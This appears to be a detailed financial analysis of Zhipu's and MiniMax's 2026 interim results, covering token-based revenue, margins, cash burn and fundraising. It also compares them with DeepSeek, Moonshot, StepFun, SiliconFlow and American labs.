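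## From spring 2026: both companies come to earn most from metered model access

In the first half of 2026, metered access to models became the largest source of revenue for both companies. Zhipu's cloud-based deployment rose from 15.2 to 86.5 per cent of its revenue, and MiniMax's Open Platform and enterprise services rose from 30.3 to 63.4 per cent. Both companies lost much less per dollar of revenue than a year earlier, but their adjusted losses grew. By the end of the summer, they had spent most of the money from their listings and raised far larger sums.

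### Shrunk or outgrown

The half-year figures come from Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which Zhipu issued under its new legal name, and from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Each company's auditor reviewed the accounts, which is a lighter check than an audit. The figures for the second half of 2025 are full-year results minus first-half results:

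| | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhipu (million yuan)** | | | |
| Cloud-based deployment | 29.1 | 161 | 825.2 |
| On-premise deployment | 161.8 | 372 | 128.7 |
| Total | 190.9 | 533 | 953.9 |
| **MiniMax (US$ million)** | | | |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 9.2 | 16.7 | 73.9 |
| Apps | 21.2 | 31.9 | 42.6 |
| Total | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 |

Zhipu's revenue from on-premise deployment, its older business, was 20.5 per cent lower than the 161.8 million yuan it earned in the first half of 2025. The fall hardly affected the revenue mix. If on-premise revenue had not fallen, the cloud would still have brought in 84 per cent of the total.

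The fall came entirely from general-purpose models for enterprises, whose revenue dropped by more than half, from 147.6 million to 67.0 million yuan. Revenue from agents for enterprises quadrupled to 55.6 million. Zhipu says it deliberately scaled back model licensing and that some customers moved to its cloud service. Both explanations are plausible, but Zhipu doesn't publish how many customers moved, so readers can't tell from the accounts how much of the decline was its choice.

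MiniMax's apps, by contrast, doubled their revenue in a year and earned a third more than in the second half of 2025. Their share of the company's revenue fell only because the Open Platform grew eightfold. MiniMax no longer publishes revenue for each app, so it is unclear whether the growth came from Hailuo, Talkie or newer products.

MiniMax also earned a larger share of its revenue in mainland China, 39.2 per cent, up from 28.2 per cent. Mainland revenue rose from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, while revenue from the rest of the world slightly more than tripled.

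### Why customers bought so many more tokens

A chatbot usually answers a question with one reply. A coding agent reads a program's files, writes a change, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, and the model reprocesses much of the earlier text at each step. If a chat exchange takes 1,000 tokens and an agent processes 25,000 tokens at each of 40 steps, the agent's task uses a million tokens and brings in as much revenue as a thousand chats at the same price per token.

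Zhipu says coding was its main source of revenue in the half, and it attributes the growth of its cloud business mainly to users consuming more tokens each day. It reports that between the start of the year and the end of August, the number of paying daily users rose about sevenfold and the number of tokens more than 40-fold. If paying users account for most of the tokens, the average paying user was consuming about six times as many as at the start of the year.

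Both companies also began selling more of this use through subscriptions. Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, had more than 242,000 paying developers when the company reported its 2025 results, according to CnTechPost. MiniMax credits the growth of its Open Platform to more paying customers, more API calls and its own subscription, the Token Plan.

China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* reported that the company served more than a million enterprise and developer customers, five times as many as six months earlier. The prospectus had counted only about 2,500 paying platform accounts, because it excluded any account that had used less than $50 worth of calls. The larger figure must include many customers who pay little or nothing.

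Zhipu raised its prices as use grew. In February it raised them by 30 per cent and ended first-purchase discounts, CnTechPost reported. Zhipu says its average API price was about 101 per cent higher at the end of August than at the start of the year. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* describes competitors Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot as cutting prices.

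Zhipu could charge more partly because computing power was scarce. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses little by raising the price, because other customers will take any capacity that some give up. Judging by their balance sheets, both companies were paying early to secure capacity. Zhipu's prepayments for "computing service fee and others" rose from 116 million yuan in December to 1,244 million in June. At MiniMax, a broader item that combines prepayments with other receivables and assets rose from $17 million to $266 million. MiniMax doesn't break this item down, but computing is its largest cost and the most likely reason for the increase.

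Zhipu also turned to Chinese chips, a move that Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* links to tighter American export controls. The company says it runs models on a cluster of more than 100,000 of these chips. In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, and met the heavy demand for it using only Chinese chips, which it had not done before. Zhipu says the chips' limited memory makes very long inputs difficult. These claims, like its earlier ones about Chinese chips, concern inference, not training.

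Zhipu attributes its growth to better models, writing that every sharp rise in revenue came after an improvement in them. The timing is consistent with this, but Zhipu was also raising prices, adding computing capacity and moving away from on-premise sales at the time, and the accounts can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Lower margins than in late 2025

Zhipu's gross margin fell from 50.0 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 26.4 per cent a year later, although the margin on its cloud business improved:

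| Zhipu's gross margin | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-based deployment | −0.4% | 22% | 24.6% |
| On-premise deployment | 59.1% | 44% | 37.9% |
| Total | 50.0% | 38% | 26.4% |

The overall margin fell because the mix shifted to the cloud. If the cloud and on-premise businesses had kept their margins from early 2025, that shift would have cut the overall margin to under 8 per cent. The better cloud margin added almost 22 points to that, and the weaker on-premise margin subtracted about three.

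Gross profit still rose, from 95.4 million to 251.6 million yuan. The cloud business supplied 81 per cent of that profit, up from none a year earlier. The low margin therefore does not imply that Zhipu would have been better off without its new customers.

Zhipu's statements about prices and costs would lead one to expect a much higher cloud margin. Besides doubling its average API price, the company says it cut the cost of inference per token by 80 per cent from the beginning of the year. In the second half of 2025, costs took about 78 per cent of cloud revenue. Applying both changes in full would give:

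$$1 - \frac{0.78 \times 0.20}{2.01} \approx 92\%$$

The actual margin was 24.6 per cent, only about two points higher than in the previous half. Timing explains part of the gap, because the price figure runs to the end of August and the January to June average would have been lower. The cheaper inference may also have applied to only some of Zhipu's traffic, and subscribers who use their plans heavily pay less per token than the API price. If the savings are as large and widespread as Zhipu suggests, the cloud margin should rise sharply in the second half of 2026. Cheaper products will put downward pressure on it, since Zhipu sells GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, its flagship in June.

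MiniMax's gross margin rose from 12.1 to 17.9 per cent over the year, which the company attributes to more efficient infrastructure. However, it fell by almost half from the second half of 2025, when it was 34 per cent. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to shareholders, gives gross profit of $20.1 million for all of 2025. Subtracting the first half leaves $16.4 million for the second, on revenue of $48.6 million.

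Between those two halves, MiniMax's revenue rose by $68 million but its gross profit rose by only $4.4 million, or six to seven cents per extra dollar of revenue.

This is surprising because the Open Platform had been by far the more profitable business, with a margin of 69.4 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, against 4.7 per cent for the apps. At those margins, the new revenue mix would have given MiniMax an overall margin of about 46 per cent. The platform could have kept its old margin only if the apps had lost $30 million on revenue of $43 million. Much more likely, the platform's margin fell. If the apps broke even, the platform's margin was about 28 per cent, close to that of Zhipu's cloud business.

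MiniMax doesn't explain the fall or give separate margins for 2026. Licences may have raised the platform's earlier margin, but they are probably now a small part of a much larger business. Price competition, expensive computing capacity and heavy use of the Token Plan could each have lowered the margin too. Before the listing, growth on the platform looked much more valuable than growth in the apps, but the advantage looks considerably smaller in these accounts.

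### What each company lost per dollar of revenue

The table continues the earlier series, with each figure as a multiple of revenue:

| | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu: research and development | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Zhipu: net loss | 12.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Zhipu: adjusted net loss | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax: research and development | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| MiniMax: net loss | 13.2 | 30.2 | 3.1 |
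| MiniMax: adjusted net loss | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The charges on early investors' shares have ended, so net loss is now close to adjusted net loss. The end of those charges is also why net loss fell, by 12 per cent at Zhipu and 11 per cent at MiniMax. News reports that Zhipu's loss had "narrowed" were correct but gave too favourable an impression, because its adjusted loss rose by 12 per cent to 1,964 million yuan. MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled to $293 million.

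Investment income slowed the rise in Zhipu's adjusted loss. The company's share of profits at businesses it partly owns and its gains on financial investments totalled 195 million yuan, up from 24 million. Without these items in either period, the adjusted loss would have grown by 22 per cent and would have been 2.3 times revenue in the first half of 2026.

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax lost slightly more per dollar of revenue than in the second half of 2025. It spent $297 million on research, compared with $253 million in all of 2025. Zhipu spent only a little more, at 2,131 million yuan ($317 million at Zhipu's rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar). MiniMax argues that its research spending grew more slowly than revenue, which "demonstrates" better research efficiency. That is true compared with a year earlier, but between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, research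 spending rose 2.3-fold and revenue 2.4-fold, so the ratio hardly changed.

Other overheads were a smaller problem than research. Both companies cut their marketing spending, and Zhipu's gross profit covered 90 per cent of its marketing and administration costs, up from a third in 2025. MiniMax's covered 36 per cent. Zhipu could therefore soon have some gross profit left for research, but it would need more than four billion yuan a year left over to pay for research at the current rate.

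### Li Di's objection

Li Di, the former head of the Chinese chatbot company Xiaoice, has objected that selling calls to a model is a return to the economics of cloud computing, in which each use consumes computing power. A company that sells finished software, by contrast, pays little for each additional copy.

Zhipu describes the change in four stages: selling models, then calls, then subscriptions and finally the results of whole tasks. It says customers of the early models bought a tool they had to build into their own systems. As models become able to do more of a job by themselves, customers can pay for something closer to the result. MiniMax similarly expects models to move from helping with single tasks to taking lasting responsibility for complicated ones.

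Li Di's point holds at each of these later stages, since a model uses computing power no matter who pays or how. But the pricing method changes who bears the risk of heavy use. With metered calls, revenue and cost rise together. With a fixed subscription, each extra token adds to the developer's cost but not its revenue, so the heaviest users are the least profitable. With a fee for each completed task, the developer keeps the savings when its model needs fewer tokens but bears the cost of failed attempts.

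The accounts support Li Di on costs. Zhipu spent 75 fen of each yuan of cloud revenue on computing and other direct costs, and its total cost of sales grew faster than its revenue. The accounts also show that such a business can have a positive margin, and established cloud providers have made large profits from the same kind of business. The objection is therefore about how high the margin can go, especially while competitors cut their prices.

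Revenue so far shows little sign of the move to subscriptions and results. Companies normally spread subscription revenue over the term, but Zhipu booked 90 per cent of its revenue at a single point in time, up from 82 per cent a year earlier. Even if the remaining 99.6 million yuan all came from cloud subscriptions, it would be 12 per cent of cloud revenue. At MiniMax, the share booked over time fell from 40 to 29 per cent. If subscriptions made up the same share of app revenue as in the first nine months of 2025, the Open Platform booked at most about $9 million over time, or an eighth of its revenue.

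This test would miss some subscriptions if the companies book them as customers use up their tokens. Zhipu also didn't open the Coding Plan to all users until August, after the period the accounts cover. Sales of task results were at an even earlier stage. Zhipu had begun trials in cybersecurity, law, finance and education, and says the trials outside cybersecurity, the most advanced area, had not yet produced significant revenue.

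Zhipu's enterprise agents, which carry out tasks inside a customer's business, give an early indication of what such work might earn. Their gross margin fell from 64.6 to 35.6 per cent as Zhipu spent more on developing and delivering them to meet each customer's needs. The company expects the margin to recover as sales grow.

### Claims about recurring revenue

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is repeat revenue from a recent month or other period, scaled up to a year. MiniMax's management said that its ARR passed $150 million in February, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax explores Star Market listing after Hong Kong debut*. That is $12.5 million a month, which is believable because MiniMax's revenue in the later accounts averaged $19.4 million a month over the half-year.

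The claim about Zhipu is bolder and less well sourced. Zhitong Finance's *The big domestic model has entered a new era*, citing another outlet's report, put Zhipu's ARR at $1 billion in July. That would be about 560 million yuan a month, four times the monthly average for Zhipu's cloud business in the first half. This is possible for a business growing so quickly. It also fits analysts' forecasts, reported by Stockopedia, of 5 billion yuan in revenue for 2026. To reach that total, Zhipu would need to average about 670 million yuan a month from July to December.

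Even so, the reported ARR is far below what Zhipu's token and price figures seem to imply. Selling 40 times as many tokens at twice the price would bring revenue to 80 times its level at the start of the year. Cloud revenue averaged 27 million yuan a month in the second half of 2025, and 80 times that is more than 2 billion yuan a month. Much of the extra use must therefore have come from subscribers paying a fixed fee, or from customers paying low prices or nothing.

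Metered revenue is also less certain to recur than contract revenue. Zhipu says the change gave it "predictable recurring revenue for the first time", but a developer who pays by the token can switch to a competitor's model at any time. By the end of June, customers had paid Zhipu 302 million yuan in advance, about two months of revenue at its average for the half-year. MiniMax held $18.3 million in advance payments, less than one month's revenue. Annualizing one strong month's revenue assumes that customers will keep buying at the same rate for another eleven months.

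Zhipu also reports a "compute multiplier", its cloud revenue per yuan spent on computing for training and inference, which it says rose about 14-fold in a year. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 29 million yuan from the cloud and spent roughly 1.2 billion on computing services, or a little over 0.02 yuan of revenue per yuan spent. If the multiplier counts the same costs, a 14-fold rise would bring it to about 0.35 yuan, still well short of covering the cost of computing.

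### How quickly the listing money went

Zhipu spent all the research money from its listing in six months, although it had planned to spend it over three years. By 30 June it had used HK$4.59 billion of the HK$4.90 billion it raised after costs, or 94 per cent, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). Zhipu expected to spend the rest, which was for partnerships and investments, by the end of September.

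MiniMax's listing raised HK$5.29 billion after costs. The initial sale raised HK$4.82 billion, and the company later issued another 4.4 million shares. By 21 August it had spent HK$3.93 billion, or 74 per cent of the total, including all the money set aside for AI infrastructure. It originally planned to spend the proceeds by the end of 2030 but now expects to finish by September 2028. Most of what remains is for hiring and training staff.

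These figures show how the companies allocated one pot of money, and a company with several pots can choose which to empty first. The change in total funds is a better guide to how fast cash was going out. Zhipu began the year with about 2.7 billion yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments. It received about 4.3 billion from the listing and borrowed another 1.5 billion from banks, and it ended June with 4.5 billion:

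$$2.7 + 4.3 + 1.5 - 4.5 = 4.0 \text{ billion yuan}$$

Zhipu therefore used about 670 million yuan a month, twice the 327 million it had assumed when it told investors how long its money would last. The half-year total includes more than 350 million yuan for two acquisitions, and a large part went on the computing prepayments, which will reduce later bills. But Zhipu's unpaid computing bills doubled to 1.43 billion yuan, and it would have used more cash if it had paid them. At the half-year's rate, the funds it held in June would have lasted less than seven months.

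The same calculation for MiniMax gives about $500 million, or $83 million a month. That is three times the $28.1 million a month forecast in its prospectus, a figure that had looked cautious at the end of 2025. The adjusted loss accounts for $293 million of the total. Most of the rest went on prepayments and similar assets, and on property and equipment, which rose from $1.6 million to $74.9 million.

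Zhipu used up its money on computing and on purchases made to secure it. Hiring was not the cause, as its permanent staff fell from 1,094 in December to 981 in June.

MiniMax expects its computing costs to rise much further. It paid Alibaba Cloud $75.6 million in the first half of 2026, almost as much as the $75.9 million it paid in all of 2025. Because Alibaba is a large shareholder, Hong Kong's rules require a limit on such dealings, and in August MiniMax proposed raising the 2026 limit from $115 million to $300 million. The new limit would allow MiniMax to spend about three times as much in the second half as in the first, though it may not spend that much. MiniMax also raised the limit on its API sales to Alibaba from $0.65 million to $7.5 million. Alibaba bought only $0.5 million of access in the first half.

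### The July share sales and the planned Shanghai listings

Both companies went back to investors in July, six months after listing. On 13 July Zhipu completed a sale of 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion), according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's filing. It raised six times as much as in January by selling fewer than half as many shares. The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion* reported that the price was 13 per cent below the market price, but it was still almost 14 times the January offer price.

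Zhipu plans to put 55 per cent of the proceeds into research, including computing and repaying loans it took out to reserve computing capacity. Another 15 per cent is for expansion and acquisitions, and 30 per cent is for working capital and other general purposes. It expects to spend it all by the end of 2027, which would mean about 1.5 billion yuan a month, more than double its monthly cash use in the first half of the year.

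MiniMax raised HK$16 billion, about US$2 billion, on much worse terms than Zhipu. China Daily put its market value at about HK$263.5 billion in early June, or roughly HK$840 a share. On 9 July a six-month ban on sales by early shareholders ended and the shares fell 18 per cent. *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu, 2026) reports that they lost another 9.8 per cent the next day, when MiniMax announced its plans to raise the money. MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* gives the final price as HK$268 a share. Buyers of the new shares received 10.2 per cent of MiniMax for HK$9.5 billion, while Zhipu's buyers had paid more than three times as much for 4.2 per cent.

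The other HK$6.5 billion came from convertible bonds, which pay no interest and fall due in 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each, 25 per cent above the price in the share sale. If the shares stay below that level, holders will probably want their money back, and MiniMax may have to repay more than it raised by listing. The company plans to spend 80 per cent of the combined proceeds on computing infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027, an extra $92.6 million a month by its own calculation.

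The two companies have also prepared to list in Shanghai, on the STAR Market for technology companies. Zhipu registered for the preliminary stage in February, replacing an earlier filing from April 2025, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu Files New IPO Registration Guidance* (2026). On 29 May, MiniMax signed an agreement for CITIC Securities to guide it through the same stage. Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) links the plan to rising computing costs and continuing losses. Asked when MiniMax might become profitable, its founder Yan Junjie told China Daily that the industry's main concern was still how to develop faster. According to Stockopedia, analysts expect Zhipu to make its first adjusted profit by 2028. Zhipu plans to have spent all the money it raised in July by then.

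## What the two companies' accounts show about other Chinese AI labs

Zhipu and MiniMax are a small sample of China's AI developers. Together they earned about 380 million yuan from customers in mainland China in 2024, or roughly 7 per cent of the market as Zhipu's consultant measured it. Reports about other labs suggest that heavy spending on training is common and that most labs now mainly sell access billed by usage. But margins and losses vary so much between labs that the two companies' ratios are a poor guide to those of other labs.

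### The Chinese market in 2024

Frost & Sullivan, Zhipu's consultant, estimated China's market for large language models at 5.3 billion yuan (about $740 million) in 2024. Companies and public bodies paid 89 per cent of that, and individuals paid the rest. The estimate counts revenue, so it leaves out models that a company runs inside its own search engine or shopping site.

The five largest sellers to institutions together had only a third of that market:

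| | Description | Revenue, billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Founded in 1999, listed in Shenzhen | 0.44 | 9.4% |
| Zhipu | Founded in 2019 | 0.31 | 6.6% |
| Company B | Founded in 1999, listed in Hong Kong and New York | 0.30 | 6.4% |
| Company C | Founded in 2014, listed in Hong Kong | 0.29 | 6.1% |
| Company D | Founded in 2000, listed in Hong Kong and on Nasdaq | 0.22 | 4.7% |

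The descriptions fit iFlytek, Alibaba, SenseTime and Baidu. Frost & Sullivan classes all four as "non-independent" because they had other businesses before they sold language models. Alibaba and Baidu had profits to spare, but SenseTime, which made its name in facial recognition, had been losing money for years. ByteDance and Tencent fit none of the descriptions, so by this count each earned less than Company D from selling models, although both use them heavily in their own apps.

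Zhipu's second place is uncertain because it was only about 10 million yuan ahead of Company B and 20 million ahead of Company C. A group that sells models together with cloud services has to decide how much of each bill to count as model revenue, and a slightly different split could have put Zhipu third or fourth. Its position as the largest independent developer looks safer, since no other independent company is in the top five.

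### Investors' money and other businesses' profits

Independent developers need investors until their sales cover their costs. Zhipu raised more than 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds before it listed. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu can pay for models with earnings from shopping, advertising, games and search. A company with a cloud business can also sell a model at little or no profit and make money on the storage and computing that customers rent with it. This may be why Alibaba and ByteDance could cut prices in 2026 while Zhipu raised its own.

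Frost & Sullivan argues that size can also deter customers, because a company may not want to buy AI from a group that competes with it in other businesses. The argument is plausible, though it favours the consultant's client.

The large groups are also strong in consumer apps. In March 2026, the three Chinese AI apps with the most monthly users were ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and the chatbot from DeepSeek, a lab known for cheap open models, according to QuestMobile figures in DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026).

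But the groups also finance their smaller competitors. Alibaba has a stake in MiniMax, and China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that both Alibaba and Tencent have stakes in Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models.

DeepSeek has no large parent company, but it took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and 10 billion from Tencent, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026). All the outside investors except a state AI fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes in DeepSeek. He is therefore under less pressure than the managers of Zhipu or MiniMax to increase sales quickly. In September he told investors that higher revenue wasn't a priority, according to the journalist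 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*.

Any average drawn from listed companies also leaves out those that gave up building general-purpose models. Zhipu and MiniMax were among the start-ups that the Chinese press called the "six tigers", along with Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. By 2026 Baichuan was concentrating on medicine and 01.AI on applications for businesses, according to 虎嗅's *阶跃星辰* (2026), a history of StepFun.

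Future listings may include companies at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the Shanghai exchange clarified its rules to help promising AI companies that don't yet have much revenue, according to *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026).

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun

The figures for these three labs come from press reports, mostly citing unnamed people, and none of them is audited:

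| | Revenue | Net loss | Recent funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 475 million yuan, January to July 2026 | 715 million yuan | 51 billion yuan in June 2026 |
| Moonshot | $300 million a year, at the rate of June 2026 | – | More than $5.5 billion since 2023 |
| StepFun | Nearly 500 million yuan in 2025 | – | More than 20 billion yuan in 2026 |

DeepSeek's revenue for those seven months was about ten times its 2025 revenue, as The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* first reported. Its loss in that period was 1.5 times its revenue, down from roughly 20 times in 2025, when it lost 935 million yuan.

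DeepSeek did better on that measure than either listed company. Zhipu's adjusted loss was 2.1 times revenue in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's was 2.5 times. Adjusted losses, which exclude charges on investors' shares, are the right comparison because DeepSeek had no outside investors for most of the period and so probably had little or no such charge.

DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the same seven months, or 23 times its revenue, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). The money paid for server rentals, chips and other equipment. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) rightly warns against treating this sum as a loss, since companies spread the cost of equipment over several years.

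It's possible to estimate how much of the spending the loss left out. A company's costs equal its revenue plus its loss, ignoring other income:

$$475 + 715 = 1{,}190 \text{ million yuan}$$

Unless DeepSeek had a lot of other income, it had not yet recorded about nine-tenths of the 11 billion yuan as an expense. It will record much of that over the next few years, so its losses will grow unless its revenue rises quickly. Zhipu buys most of its computing as a service and records the cost as it uses it, which makes its losses look larger than those of a lab that buys chips.

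DeepSeek's gross margin was 44.6 per cent overall and 82.9 per cent on API sales. Nearly all its revenue comes from the API, so serving API customers must have cost about 80 million yuan, out of a total cost of revenue of about 263 million. Most of the rest was probably spent on its chatbot, which is free and carries no advertising. Free users reduced MiniMax's margin in the same way before it listed.

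DeepSeek also resembles MiniMax in using most of its computing power for training. Training new models takes more than 70 per cent of DeepSeek's computing power, according to 张. At MiniMax, training accounted for 79 per cent of cloud spending on training and inference in the first nine months of 2025.

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The June figure equals $25 million a month, close to Zhipu's average of about $24 million a month in the first half. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and demand for it strained the company's computing capacity. By September investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion. It had also applied to list in Hong Kong, but the application was confidential and did not make its accounts public.

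Unlike Zhipu and MiniMax, StepFun earns its money chiefly by supplying models to manufacturers of phones and other devices. It expected revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). By its own count, manufacturers including Oppo and Honor had installed its models on more than 42 million phones by early 2026. Even if all of its 2025 revenue had come from those phones, StepFun would have earned only about 12 yuan from each. In October it began selling its own phone for 3,999 yuan, which could earn far more per customer but also makes StepFun responsible for hardware, sales and repairs. Zhipu's and MiniMax's accounts are little help in judging that plan.

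Not all Chinese AI companies have large losses relative to revenue. Wenge AI, founded by scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lost 167 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 405 million, or about 0.4 yuan per yuan of revenue, according to KrASIA's *Wenge AI gears up for Hong Kong IPO*. Its gross margin was 51.2 per cent, about the same as Zhipu's in early 2025, so its much smaller loss must come from lower spending on research and overheads. Its revenue grew by only about 27 per cent a year.

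### SiliconFlow: selling access to other companies' models

If training is what makes these labs lose so much, a company that sells access to models it didn't build might be expected to do better. SiliconFlow, founded in Beijing in August 2023, is such a company. It rents computing power, runs more than 170 models on it, most of them open-source, and charges customers for tokens. It also installs its software on customers' own machines. When it applied to list in Hong Kong in 2026, it published audited accounts:

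| SiliconFlow | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.3 million yuan | 55.3 million yuan |
| Gross margin, cloud services | −271.6% | −119.0% |
| Gross margin, on-premise | 92.4% | 82.5% |
| Gross margin, total | 39.4% | −24.0% |
| Net loss as a multiple of revenue | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Adjusted net loss as a multiple of revenue | 7.4 | 3.4 |

In 2025 SiliconFlow spent 2.19 yuan to deliver each yuan of cloud services. That figure excludes token vouchers worth 54.2 million yuan, which the company gave away to attract customers and booked as marketing, according to 经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026). MiniMax counts the computing used by free users as a cost of sales. If SiliconFlow had treated its vouchers the same way, its total gross margin would have been about minus 122 per cent.

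SiliconFlow spent 209 million yuan on research, or 3.8 times its revenue. Part of this went to share awards and part to making models run well on different chips. MiniMax, which trains its own models, spent 3.2 times its revenue on research that year.

A company that hosts open models has little control over its prices, because anyone with cheaper computing can offer the same model for less. DeepSeek reportedly earns a margin of 83% on its API sales. It would attribute that to efficiency, since it has found ways to serve customers with fewer chips, but owning a model that customers ask for by name must also help.

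SiliconFlow's results may also look worse than the business is. It rented capacity ahead of demand, and the tokens it processed daily rose from 163 billion in December 2025 to 579 billion in April 2026. If the same machines handled much of the extra traffic, its cloud margin should have improved. SiliconFlow needed that improvement because it ended 2025 with enough money for about 18 months at that year's rate of spending.

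### OpenAI and Anthropic

The American labs OpenAI and Anthropic are so much larger that ratios to revenue can be misleading. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's was $11.5 billion in the second, according to figures 智东西 took from The Information. Zhipu and MiniMax had combined revenue of about $259 million in the first half of the year, roughly what OpenAI took in every four days in the first quarter.

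Research costs don't have to grow in step with sales, so a small lab can spend far less than a large one and still spend more relative to its revenue. Zhipu and MiniMax spent about $614 million on research in the first half of 2026, or 2.4 times their combined revenue. That would have been 11 per cent of OpenAI's revenue for a single quarter. The two Chinese companies' losses are large relative to revenue mainly because their revenue is so small, and they would have to spend much more to match the American labs' research.

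Gross margin is less sensitive to size. These are the figures for the most recent periods:

| | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | January to June 2026 | 26.4% |
| MiniMax | January to June 2026 | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek | January to July 2026 | 44.6% |
| OpenAI | January to March 2026 | 39% |
| Anthropic | 2026, forecast | 63% |

In 2025 Zhipu's gross margin was 41 per cent, coincidentally close to Anthropic's 40 per cent. Zhipu still earned most of its money from on-premise deployment, while Anthropic grew mainly by selling model access and coding tools to businesses and developers. Once Zhipu moved into that business, its margin fell well below Anthropic's. Higher prices probably explain part of Anthropic's advantage. Differences in how the companies book the cost of free users may also affect the comparison, especially for OpenAI, which has very many.

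A comparison of MiniMax's headline net loss with an American lab's would mostly reflect differences in accounting rules. International standards required MiniMax to include changes in the value of investors' preferred shares in its net loss, whereas American rules usually leave them out. Without that charge, MiniMax's 2025 loss would have been about $3.60 for each dollar of revenue instead of $24.

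### Whether Chinese customers pay too little

The growth of 2026 suggests that customers had held back from buying AI because the models weren't yet good enough. Before 2026, the simple explanation for how Zhipu and MiniMax earned their money was that Chinese customers pay little for software, so a lab has to install models by hand, as Zhipu did, or sell abroad, as MiniMax did.

The evidence that people in China won't pay much for AI is strongest for consumers. Individuals in China spent 0.6 billion yuan on language models in 2024, or less than half a yuan per person. MiniMax earned about 70 per cent of its revenue abroad that year. Weak models can't fully explain why it earned less in China, because its foreign customers used MiniMax models too, though much of the foreign revenue came from advertisers rather than users. StepFun closed its companion-chat app, and DeepSeek hasn't tried to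 charge for its chatbot. SiliconFlow's 716,000 customers for shared cloud services paid an average of 20 yuan each in 2025.

Institutions, by contrast, do pay for software, as the margins on on-premise deployment show. SiliconFlow's 20 on-premise customers paid an average of 1.3 million yuan in 2025, at a gross margin of 82.5 per cent, and Zhipu's on-premise gross margin was 66 per cent in 2024. Zhipu says on-premise deployment suits organisations with sensitive data, which seems a better explanation for its popularity than reluctance to pay.

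Prices are weaker evidence than they look. The journalist 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, gives these prices for a million tokens of output in August 2026:

| Model | Price |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, before the August increase | $0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | $3.96 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $15 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | $25 |

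Developers around the world buy from DeepSeek, so Chinese customers alone can't explain its low prices. Competition between open models is a likelier cause. Moonshot could charge 60 per cent of Anthropic's price and still have more demand than it could easily serve. This supports the view that customers will pay for a Chinese model once it is good enough, though it doesn't show how many of those customers are in China.

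Liang told investors that DeepSeek's price rise had not driven customers away. The company's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in September, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. But the price of V4-Pro's output rose at least 2.3-fold, which could by itself account for most or all of that growth, so customers may have stayed without buying many more tokens.

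MiniMax provides the best evidence of growth inside China because it reports revenue by region. Its mainland sales grew faster than its sales abroad and accounted for 43 per cent of the total increase in revenue between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Mainland sales could hardly have grown that way, even from a low base, if Chinese customers were unwilling to pay.

Along with better models, the spread of coding agents and the shortage of computing power raised revenue. Anthropic's sales were also growing rapidly at the time, so some of the Chinese labs' growth came from a worldwide rise in demand.

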